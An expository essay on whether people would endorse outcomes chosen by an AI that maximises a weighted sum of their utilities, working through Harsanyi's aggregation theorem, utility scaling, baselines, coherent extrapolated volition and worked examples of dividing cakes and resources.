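# When an AI maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, do those people endorse the result?

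## The proposal and what it means to endorse an outcome

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend and prefer, and with the norms people hold them to. Early approaches mostly considered one person and one machine. But a powerful system will usually affect many people who want different things, so its designers must also work out how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, a problem economists had long studied. Developers already face this problem when they train language models on human judgments of the models' answers. Halpern (2026) points out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that once the judges really disagree, fitting a single score to their judgments becomes "a form of preference aggregation".

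Under one simple proposal, an AI learns what each person wants, records it as a number for every outcome, multiplies each person's numbers by a weight, adds up the results for each outcome, and brings about the outcome with the highest total. If the AI has learned everyone's wishes correctly, would those people endorse the outcome it chooses?

### Two people and one machine

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, sets the problem up with two parties, who might be nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI together, or a couple with a household robot. In his worked example Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. It can give Alice the whole cake, give Bob the whole cake, or give them half each. Alice puts no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and so does Bob. (Critch built the example to study what happens when the two hold different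 beliefs. Assume for now that they agree on all the facts.)

The robot maximises Alice's utility times her weight plus Bob's utility times his, with weights that add up to 1. Splitting the cake scores 20 whatever the weights are. Giving Alice everything scores 30 times her weight, which beats 20 only if her weight is above two thirds. So the robot splits the cake if the weights are between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives all of it to the person with the larger weight.

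For any number of people the rule is:

$$\text{choose the } x \text{ that maximises } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(x), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Here x ranges over the outcomes the AI could bring about, u_i is person i's utility function, and w_i is person i's weight. A positively weighted person has a weight above zero. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this approach, which they call "preference aggregation". They trace much of its appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives the weighted sum from a few conditions on rational choice.

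### What the numbers mean

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures preference, and preferences need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners. That person's utility function ranks giving to charity higher. Alice's utility may depend on what happens to Bob, or to people she will never meet.

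An AI needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because most of its actions have uncertain results. The standard way to judge such an action is by its expected utility, which is the sum of the possible results' utilities, each weighted by the probability of that result. This requires the gaps between utilities to be meaningful, not only their order. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry 5, and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

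Utilities get their meaning from a person's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure Bangkok's utility, we can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller likes the lottery exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of three quarters, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

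But the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok gets 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the new list represents exactly the same preferences. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they use different zero points and units to describe the same temperatures.

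This freedom is harmless for one person's decisions, but in a sum over several people, only adding a constant is harmless. Adding a constant to all of Bob's utilities raises the total for every division of the cake by the same amount, so the robot's choice doesn't change. Changing his unit can change the choice. If we divide Bob's numbers by ten, they become 0, 2 and 3, which describe his preferences just as well. But with equal weights of one half, giving Alice the whole cake now scores 15 and splitting it scores 11, so Bob gets none.

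Asking Bob about more gambles would not settle which unit is right. The encyclopedia entry notes that two travellers can agree on every choice and every lottery even if one is delighted by Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. A weight of one half therefore means little until someone decides how large Bob's unit is relative to Alice's.

### What the sum guarantees, and what accurate inference leaves open

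A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. When every weight is positive, any outcome that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because a Pareto improvement would raise at least one term and lower none, pushing the total above its maximum. In the other direction, Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, credit Harsanyi with showing that when people share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted combination of their utilities.

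Pareto-optimality doesn't guarantee that everyone would endorse the outcome. All three ways of dividing the cake are Pareto-optimal, since switching from one to another makes someone worse off. Critch makes the same point about two nations. A machine that serves one nation and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal, but the ignored nation would never agree to it.

The assumption of accurate inference, that the AI knows every u_i, is generous. Critch calls it "notoriously difficult" to specify a person's utility function to a machine explicitly, and he lists the alternative, having the machine learn the function, among the problems still to be solved. The assumption rules out failures in which the machine misreads people. It doesn't settle the units of each person's utility, because no fact about Bob's preferences fixes them. It also doesn't settle the weights or whose preferences the AI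 should count.

The formula also doesn't specify which of a person's preferences to include. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate what people prefer for their own welfare from what they prefer all things considered, and give the example of a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users say they would enjoy having it. The same users might answer differently if asked to consider law and morality too, and both answers can be accurate.

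Changes in preferences over time cause a similar difficulty. People's preferences adapt to what is available to them, and people sometimes try to change them, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it more. An AI could know exactly what a woman wants at twenty and what she will want at sixty and still have no instruction about which preferences to serve.

### Endorsement as a comparison with the baseline

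Call the baseline what each person would get if nobody built the AI, or if nobody put it to this use. Person i endorses the outcome x if x is better than the baseline by that person's own preferences:

$$u_i(x) > b_i$$

where b_i is the utility that person i assigns to the baseline. If the results are uncertain, both sides are expected utilities.

Changing the units or zero point of Bob's utility function does not affect which outcomes he endorses, because both sides of the inequality change together. The AI's choice, however, depends on how Bob's utilities compare with Alice's. Nothing in the setup makes the two tests agree, and in the cake example they easily give different results.

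| Division of the cake | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 21 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 9 |

Suppose Alice and Bob would have split the cake without the robot, and the robot gives Alice a weight of 0.7 and Bob 0.3. It hands Alice the whole cake. Bob's utility drops from 20 to 0, even though he has positive weight and the robot understands him perfectly.

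Even with equal weights, one person may not endorse the result. Suppose the cake was Bob's to begin with. Without the robot he would have eaten all of it, so his baseline is 30 and Alice's is 0. The robot now splits the cake. Alice endorses this, but Bob doesn't, because he has lost ten points. The split may well seem fairer than Bob eating the whole cake, but that is a separate question from whether he endorses it.

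Both cases arise because the formula does not include the baseline. Critch raises this point for parties bargaining over a shared machine. Each party has a best alternative if the talks fail, and a policy that maximises the weighted sum can leave a party worse off than that.

### Other senses of approval

Comparing an outcome with the baseline is a narrow test, and people often mean something else when they say they approve of a decision.

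Whether people endorse an outcome can depend on whether they are asked before or after the result is known. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will both go blind unless a stranger gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with considerably impaired sight, at a utility of 0.8 each. The second leaves one boy with excellent sight, at 1, and the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine therefore has an expected utility of 0.825 for each boy, so a guardian who cared only about Adam would choose it, as would a guardian who cared only about Bill. Afterwards, the boy with 0.65 would have been better off with the first. If the first medicine is the baseline, both boys endorse the second in advance, but only one still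 does afterwards.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that the stranger should give the first medicine. She knows that whichever boy loses, she would think it wrong to sacrifice him for the other's gain once she learned his name, so she may as well act on that judgment now. This argument depends on her special concern for whoever ends up worse off. An AI that adds utilities with equal weights gives that boy no extra weight. It compares totals of 1.65 and 1.6 whichever boy loses, so learning who loses would never change its choice. The argument therefore gives people who were content with the sum no reason to abandon it, though one boy will still wish that the AI had chosen otherwise.

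People also approve or disapprove of procedures. Bob might lose the cake on a coin toss he had agreed to and have no complaint. Alice might get all of it and still object that the manufacturer set her weight at 0.7 without asking anyone. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) had this kind of approval in mind when it recommended voting and broad public deliberation for choosing the principles that AI systems follow, because principles chosen this way could enjoy "widespread legitimacy". Comparing u_i(x) with b_i misses what people think of the procedure unless their utility functions already cover how decisions get made. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve keep any interest in fair treatment out of the utilities they use, so that they can weigh fairness separately.

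Whether a person endorses an outcome also depends on which version of the person judges it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants the request but doesn't help him. An AI that maximises Fred's utility function will give him box B without altering his preferences, because the function ranks having the diamond above not having it. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred hates Steve but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and if he had less hatred in him he would be horrified by the plan. Here the actual Fred and the improved Fred rank the outcomes themselves differently. The improved Fred's ranking is an example of idealised preferences, which are what a person would want if better informed and after more reflection. Whether the actual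 Fred has any reason to accept them as his own is in dispute, and Yudkowsky himself warns people against overriding a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees.

The best-known proposal to serve the idealised preferences of all humanity is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we wish we were. The AI would work out what every living human would want under those conditions, and act where the answers agree. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might override a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives all living people equal weight, including small children and tribes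 who have never heard of AI. He reserves the scheme for a very advanced system whose builders already know how to align it, which rules out the first such system anyone builds. In that account, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree on them. A weighted sum, by contrast, ranks every pair of outcomes, including those that differ only in pizza toppings, however divided people are.

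## Why a weighted sum: Harsanyi's theorem and what it guarantees

An AI could add people's utilities, multiply them, consider only whoever is worst off, or add them and then subtract a penalty for inequality. The main argument for simply adding them, with weights, is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi had a moral observer in mind, but the theorem applies equally well to an AI. If the people and the AI all obey the axioms of expected utility, and the AI respects every preference that all the people share, then the AI must be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities.

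### The premises

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
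- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when we mix the same chance of C into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms has a utility function of the kind that the traveller's lotteries measured.

The Pareto principle requires the AI to respect shared preferences. If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, and someone likes it more, the AI must prefer it.

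The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, because the lotteries have given probabilities, as in roulette. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the theorem fails when people differ in what they believe as well as in what they want.

Given all this, the AI's utility function W has the following form for every lottery p:

$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + a_2U_2(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b$$

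Apart from the harmless constant b, this is the weighted sum from the original proposal.

### Where the addition comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Ann and Bob are getting fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0. Ann's utility for an apple is a, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and otherwise a coconut. Bob's utility for a strawberry is s, measured the same way.

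We also set a scale for the AI's utility: 1 for giving Ann and Bob a banana each, and 0 for giving them a coconut each. Let w be the AI's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v its utility for the reverse. We want to find its utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. Ann is indifferent between this and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a, and Bob gets a coconut either way. Since both people are indifferent, the AI must be too. The gamble is worth a·w to the AI, so the apple and coconut must also be worth a·w. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob are worth s·v.

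Now compare two ways of using a fair coin. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Both people are indifferent, so the AI must be indifferent too. If x is the utility we are looking for, then

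$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac12\,(a\,w) + \tfrac12\,(s\,v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = a\,w + s\,v$$

The weighted sum gets its addition from expected utility, which adds up the utilities of possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Pareto principle extends this addition to people, because it requires the AI to be indifferent between two people benefiting together and benefiting separately, as long as each person's chance of benefiting is the same.

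This proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. The cake example breaks that assumption, since Alice and Bob can't both have the whole cake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds without the assumption, but the proof then needs linear algebra and the weights may no longer be unique.

### What makes the weights positive

The sign of the weights depends on how strong a Pareto principle we assume. Pivato sets out the versions side by side in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, following the economist John Weymark.

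| What the AI must do | Weights |
| --- | --- |
| Be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent | Any sign |
| Also rank p at least as high as q whenever everyone does | Zero or positive |
| Also prefer p if, in addition, someone prefers p | Positive |

Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only the condition in the top row. An AI that meets only this condition could put a negative weight on Bob and work against him.

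Even the strongest condition doesn't always determine unique weights. If Ann and Bob have identical utility functions, then the weights (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and even (2, −1) all give the same objective. Pivato makes the weights unique, up to a common multiple, by adding the condition that for each person there is some pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

### What the theorem leaves open

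The theorem shows that some weights exist, but it provides no way to choose them. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the units of people's utilities so that all the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no premise of the theorem justifies this.

Amartya Sen complained that weights which depend on the utility functions being added don't amount to utilitarianism. Mongin (1994) answered by proving a version of the theorem for rules that must handle many different sets of utility functions. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin prove a related version with fixed weights. To make the weights equal, which Harsanyi's premises alone don't do, they add a fairness premise that swapping two people's utility levels makes no difference.

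The theorem's premises also don't involve the baseline, so the robot that favoured Alice satisfies all of them. Maximising the sum does guarantee that not everyone loses. If the AI could have left everyone at the baseline but chose outcome x instead, then x has at least as high a weighted total, so at least one positively weighted person, and possibly only one, does at least as well as before.

*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* points out that a benefit to a million people counts a million times as much as the same benefit to one typical person among them. A small gain for each person in a large enough crowd will therefore outweigh any loss to Bob, as long as his weight stays fixed.

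### Mennen's argument about AI

Alex Mennen applied the theorem to AI design in the LessWrong essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. (CEV is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.) Mennen assumes that the people and the AI all obey the expected-utility axioms, and that there is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. Under these assumptions, an AI that maximises anything other than a weighted sum will, in some possible choice, go against a preference that everyone shares. Mennen's unanimity condition applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option, so some people can have zero weight.

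To see how this happens, take an AI that dislikes inequality. It adds Ann's and Bob's utilities, but subtracts half a point whenever one of them gets a banana and the other a coconut. Offer it these two lotteries:

- Together: a coin toss decides whether both get bananas or both get coconuts.
- Apart: there is a 2 per cent chance that both get bananas, and otherwise a coin toss decides which of them gets the only one.

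Ann and Bob each have a 50 per cent chance of a banana under Together and a 51 per cent chance under Apart. Both prefer Apart, but the AI picks Together because it scores Together at 1 and Apart at 0.53.

Mennen replies to people who want a term for equality that equality matters because people are risk averse, and that their utility functions already include this risk aversion. But Ann and Bob might also dislike inequality for its own sake. Their utility functions should then include that dislike, and they may no longer prefer Apart.

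One reader replied to Mennen that nobody has to accept a theorem's conclusion, since people who dislike it can ask which premise to give up. The same reader noted that Mennen had assumed, only in passing, that the people and their preferences are fixed. An AI that can create, remove or alter people could change what it is supposed to maximise.

Another reader wanted to require that the AI leave nobody worse off, in expectation, than they would be without it, but this conflicts with the other premises. For example, one agent might only want most of the universe turned into paperclips, and another might only want the same for staples. Without the AI they would fight, each with a 30 per cent chance of winning, so both would prefer a fair coin toss for the whole universe. But an AI that weights them unequally gives everything to the agent it favours. If the weights are equal, the AI has no reason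 to toss the coin, because giving everything to either agent scores just as well. A third reader thought the requirement itself was unreasonable, because it would protect a kidnapper who benefits from keeping a slave.

Another objection was that a strategy may be worth adopting even if it could sometimes lead to a bad choice. That depends on how likely the bad choice is and how much would be lost by making it. The theorem establishes neither, but a later result partly establishes how much would be lost.

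### When the AI respects unanimity only approximately

Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, asks what happens if the AI is allowed to overrule unanimous preferences by a small amount, ε. Whenever everyone likes x at least as much as y, the AI's utility for x may fall below its utility for y, but by no more than ε. Nascimento proves that this holds exactly when some weighted sum with non-negative weights satisfies

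$$\left|\,u_0(x) - \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i(x) + b\Big)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \quad\text{for every } x$$

where u_0 is the AI's own utility function. An AI that nearly respects unanimity is therefore nearly maximising a weighted sum, and the error is at most half of ε.

The inequality-averse AI is an example. Without the 2 per cent chance in Apart, both people are indifferent between the two lotteries, but the AI still scores Together at 1 and Apart at 0.5. This difference of 0.5 is the largest violation in any choice, so there is a weighted sum within 0.25 of the AI's utility function. That sum is Ann's utility plus Bob's, minus 0.25. It differs from the AI's utility by exactly 0.25 for each of the four ways of handing out bananas and coconuts.

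Conversely, when there are finitely many outcomes, an AI whose utility function is at least some distance from every such weighted sum must, in some choice, overrule unanimity by at least twice that distance. This quantifies Mennen's warning, but we can't infer from it how often the AI would face such a choice. Nor can we infer how much the people would lose, because that amount is measured in the AI's units.

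Nascimento also shows that the bound can be uninformative. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, and the AI's utility depends only on a difference to which both are indifferent, then ε must be as large as the full range of the AI's utilities, and any function would satisfy the bound. Strictly positive weights require a stronger condition than near-unanimity, so an AI that satisfies near-unanimity can still approximate a weighted sum that gives someone zero weight.

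### People who break the axioms

Real people often violate the independence axiom. In the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais, many people would take a million dollars for certain over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices, so even an AI that had learned these people's preferences perfectly would have no utility functions for them to include in the weighted sum.

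Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, defended the postulates behind expected utility as "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". This may be right about how people should choose, but then the AI would have to use corrected preferences. Harsanyi had accepted in 1955 that one might fall back on idealised preferences, meaning what people would prefer with perfect information and careful reasoning. Somebody who still wants the certain million after hearing the argument might not endorse what an AI does on behalf of a more consistent version of them.

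People are also sometimes unable to rank two lotteries, which violates completeness. Economists model such a person with a set of utility functions instead of one. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility, and leaves the two unranked if the functions order them differently. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that under the ordinary Pareto principle, each utility function in the planner's own set must be a weighted sum of functions from the individuals' sets.

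That result lets the planner ignore people's doubts. Suppose everyone in a town is torn between two ways of weighing parks against housing. A planner who adopts just one of them satisfies the ordinary principle, despite being more decided than anyone in the town. To rule this out, Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a second principle that the planner must not consider one lottery at least as good as another if no individual does. They prove that, if everyone clearly ranks some pair of outcomes the same way, this principle holds exactly when, for every choice of one utility function from each person's set, some weighted sum of the chosen functions is in the planner's set.

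Weighted sums therefore still apply when preferences are incomplete, but there are now many of them. Different sums will often rank different actions highest, so an AI that has to act needs a further rule for choosing.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi thought his theorems gave a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), the theorems first won acclaim as contributions to social ethics, until Sen criticised them as barely relevant to it.

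Sen's objection, which Weymark developed further, is that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles. Suppose someone prefers 500 dollars for certain to an even chance of 1,000 dollars or nothing. Their utility function rises more over the first 500 dollars than over the second. This may be because the first 500 dollars do them more good, or only because they dislike risk.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why the difference between utility and well-being matters. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Giving two people 5 units of well-being each produces the same total well-being as giving one of them 10 and the other 0. But the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one. An AI that maximises the sum of utilities would choose the equal split. It would be following prioritarianism, a rival of utilitarianism that gives extra importance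 to the worse off.

One reply is to assume that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it has higher expected well-being. Utility then rises in proportion to well-being. But this makes an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it just as good as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe. Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no exact scale, much as "twice the size" of a box could refer to its height or its volume, so Harsanyi was free to choose one. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position and think the critics have shown only that these utilities might not measure welfare.

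The objection is a bigger problem for utilitarianism than for the proposal for AI. Bob can tell whether he endorses an outcome without knowing how much good it does him. But a developer who defends Bob's loss by saying that the outcome produced the most welfare overall would have to answer Sen's objection.

### Fair lotteries

Diamond (1967) argued against the premise that the planner should obey the expected-utility axioms in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Suppose there is one kidney and two patients with an equal claim to it. Most people would toss a coin. But a planner who maximises expected utility and considers the two outcomes equally good must consider the toss no better than giving the kidney to whichever patient comes first on the list, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities.

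The usual reply is that the outcomes are poorly described. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, and if the patients care about the difference, their utility functions should reflect it. The sum can then favour the toss, but only if the patients do care and the AI treats the way it decides as part of the outcome.

The alternative is an AI that doesn't maximise expected utility. It could take each patient's expected utility, with 1 for getting the kidney and 0 for not getting it, and maximise the sum of the square roots. Giving the kidney to one patient scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 1.4. This AI never overrules a unanimous preference, because its score rises whenever one person's expected utility rises and no one else's falls. So Mennen's warning about objectives other than a weighted sum applies only to AIs that obey the axioms.

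But giving them up also creates a problem. Once the coin has landed, giving the kidney to the winner scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.4. Unless the AI commits itself to the first result, it will keep tossing and neither patient will get the kidney.

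## When everyone ends up better off than without the AI

An AI that could have left everyone at the baseline can't make everyone worse off, whatever the weights. If it could have made everyone better off, some weights would lead it to do so. Whether a particular set of weights has this effect depends mostly on the shape of people's preferences.

### What holds for any weights

If the AI could leave everyone at the baseline but chooses x* instead, the weighted total of x* is at least as high as the baseline's. Subtracting one from the other gives

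$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(u_i(x^*) - b_i\big) \ge 0$$

Each bracket is one person's gain over the baseline, with losses counted as negative, so the people with positive weights can't all lose. If some available outcome is better than the baseline for all of them, the sum is positive and at least one of them strictly gains.

The inequality also limits how much anyone can lose, because the weighted losses can't exceed the weighted gains. If Bob has a weight of 0.4 and Alice has 0.6, Bob can lose 15 points only if Alice gains at least 10. But the inequality doesn't protect Bob from a loss if Alice gains enough from it.

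The assumption that the AI can restore the baseline may fail, because switching itself off doesn't bring back a world in which nobody built it. Its builders have already spent money on it, and rival countries may have reacted. If the AI can't make up for these losses, everyone may end up worse off than without it, even though it picks the best outcome still available.

### Weights that leave everyone better off

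For the second result, we plot each available outcome as a point, with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. If the AI may use lotteries, every point on the straight line between two available points is also available, because a lottery between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities from those outcomes, weighted by probability. The available points therefore form a convex region, one without dents or holes. We also assume the region is bounded and includes its edge.

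Suppose some available point y is better than the baseline for both people. Let z be the point with the largest unweighted total among the available points that give each person at least as much as y. Then z is Pareto-optimal, because any Pareto improvement on z would also give each person at least as much as y and would have a larger total.

The points that would be better than z for both people also form a convex region, and none of them is available. Two convex regions that don't overlap can be separated by a straight line, or by a plane or its equivalent when there are more people. The slope of this line gives the weights, and no available point has a higher weighted total than z. If a weight were negative, the region of better points would cross the line, because it extends without limit towards higher utility for each person. So z maximises a weighted sum with no negative weights, and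 it leaves everyone better off than at the baseline.

One of these weights might be zero. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows a region whose right-hand edge is partly vertical. The Pareto-optimal point at the top of the vertical part maximises a weighted sum only if the second person's weight is zero, and then every point below it on that part scores just as well. The paper also cites a theorem by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell that every Pareto-optimal point is a limit of points that maximise sums with strictly positive weights. Since z is strictly better than the baseline for everyone, so are the points close enough to it. Some strictly positive weights therefore lead to an outcome that everyone endorses.

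Without lotteries, the result can fail. Suppose the AI has three options, which give Alice and Bob utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the baseline is (3, 3). The third is the only option both endorse, but the AI never chooses it. If the weights sum to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so one of the first two options always scores at least 5, while the third always scores 4. If lotteries are allowed, the AI can toss a fair coin between the first two options, which gives each person an expected utility of 5. With equal weights, this lottery ties for the highest score. *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) contains a more extreme case from committee elections, where a voter's utility for a committee is the sum of their utilities for its members. A Pareto-optimal committee can have no member in common with any committee that maximises a positively weighted sum of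 voters' utilities.

The result also requires an outcome that benefits everyone. When there isn't one, the AI can still choose an outcome that leaves someone below the baseline. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) gives an example in which two players each get 0 without a compromise, and 0 is already the best that player 1 can get. Another available outcome gives player 1 a utility of −1 and player 2 a utility of 3. Treutlein normalises the two utility functions by their variance, which here gives them equal weight, so maximising their sum selects the second outcome and leaves player 1 worse off than if they had refused to compromise.

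### Sharing 100 units

Suppose Alice and Bob each have 30 units of some resource without the AI. With the AI there are 100 units to divide, and the AI gives Alice a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4. Both care only about their own units and have the same utility function. Bob's share depends on how fast the value of an extra unit falls as a person gets more.

If utility is linear, meaning that every unit is worth as much as the last, each unit adds 0.6 to the weighted sum if it goes to Alice and 0.4 if it goes to Bob, so the AI gives all 100 units to Alice.

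If utility is the square root of a person's units, the AI keeps giving units to Alice until one more would add as much to the total if it went to Bob. When Alice has a units and her weight is w, this happens at

$$\frac{w}{2\sqrt{a}} = \frac{1-w}{2\sqrt{100-a}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{a}{100-a} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^2$$

With w = 0.6 the ratio is 2.25, so Alice gets about 69 units and Bob about 31. Bob endorses this, but only just.

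If utility is the logarithm of a person's units, doubling someone's units always adds the same amount of utility. The same calculation then gives each person a share equal to their weight, so Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 40.

Both people endorse the result whenever Alice gets more than 30 and less than 70 units. The last column shows which weights achieve this.

| Utility of c units | Alice's and Bob's units at weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Alice's weights that both endorse |
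| --- | --- | --- |
| c | 100 and 0 | only 0.5, with luck |
| √c | 69 and 31 | about 0.396 to 0.604 |
| log c | 60 and 40 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

In the linear case, a weight of exactly 0.5 makes every division of the 100 units score the same. The even split is then one of the highest-scoring outcomes, so the existence result still holds, but giving everything to Alice scores just as high. The AI would need some other reason to choose a division that both people endorse.

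With square-root utilities, the chosen weights are barely inside the range. A weight of 0.61 for Alice would leave Bob with 29 units. The ranges also assume that both people's utilities can be measured on the same scale.

### When the AI creates a great deal

Suppose the AI makes 60,000 units available, a thousand times what Alice and Bob had between them. With logarithmic utility, Bob's share still equals his weight, so any weight above 0.05 per cent gives him more than 30 units. With square-root utility, he needs about 2.2 per cent. With linear utility, the growth doesn't help Bob if Alice's weight is above 0.5, because she gets all 60,000 units.

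The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses logarithmic utility to argue that growth on this scale would also make people less greedy. If someone starts with half of all resources and the total grows by 50 per cent, keeping half multiplies their holdings by 1.5, while taking 90 per cent multiplies them by 2.7 and more than doubles their gain in utility. If the total grows a thousandfold, the two choices multiply their holdings by 1,000 and 1,800, and taking 90 per cent adds only about 9 per cent to the gain in utility. Taking that much might also start a war, so a reasonably fair share seems the better choice.

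This argument is about how people see their options before the growth happens. Taking 90 per cent instead of half adds the same logarithmic utility whether the total is small or large, but the essay concedes that people don't think this way. Most would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. As the total grows, an AI that adds logarithmic utilities favours Alice as much as before and still gives her 60 per cent, but Bob's 40 per cent is now worth much more than his baseline.

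Growth may also change which preferences matter. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that very rich people would spend most of their resources on whichever of their wants have the most slowly diminishing returns. Some wants may not have diminishing returns at all. For example, someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own as many galaxies as possible.

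We can add a small want of this kind to the example. Let each person's utility be the natural logarithm of their units plus one hundredth of their units. With 100 units to divide and the original weights, Alice gets about 65 and Bob about 35, which is close to the logarithmic result. With 60,000 units, Bob gets about 200 and Alice gets the rest. Bob still endorses this, but he would get fewer than 30 units if his weight fell below about 19 per cent. With purely logarithmic utility, that threshold was 0.05 per cent. Further growth hardly lowers the new threshold, because past a certain point the AI gives almost every new unit to the person with the larger weight.

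### Linear preferences and shared goods

Linear preferences did so badly because every unit had to go to either Alice or Bob. Suppose each unit could instead go to something they both like, which gives each of them a fraction h of the utility they would get from having the unit to themselves. Whenever h exceeds the larger of the two weights, the AI will put all 100 units to this shared use. If h is 0.7, both people then get a utility of 70.

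In an example from Forethought, some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, and they might agree on a society that is both very blissful and very wise. But such hybrids are unlikely when each side's ideal use of resources is very specific. Two people who both think worship is important but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

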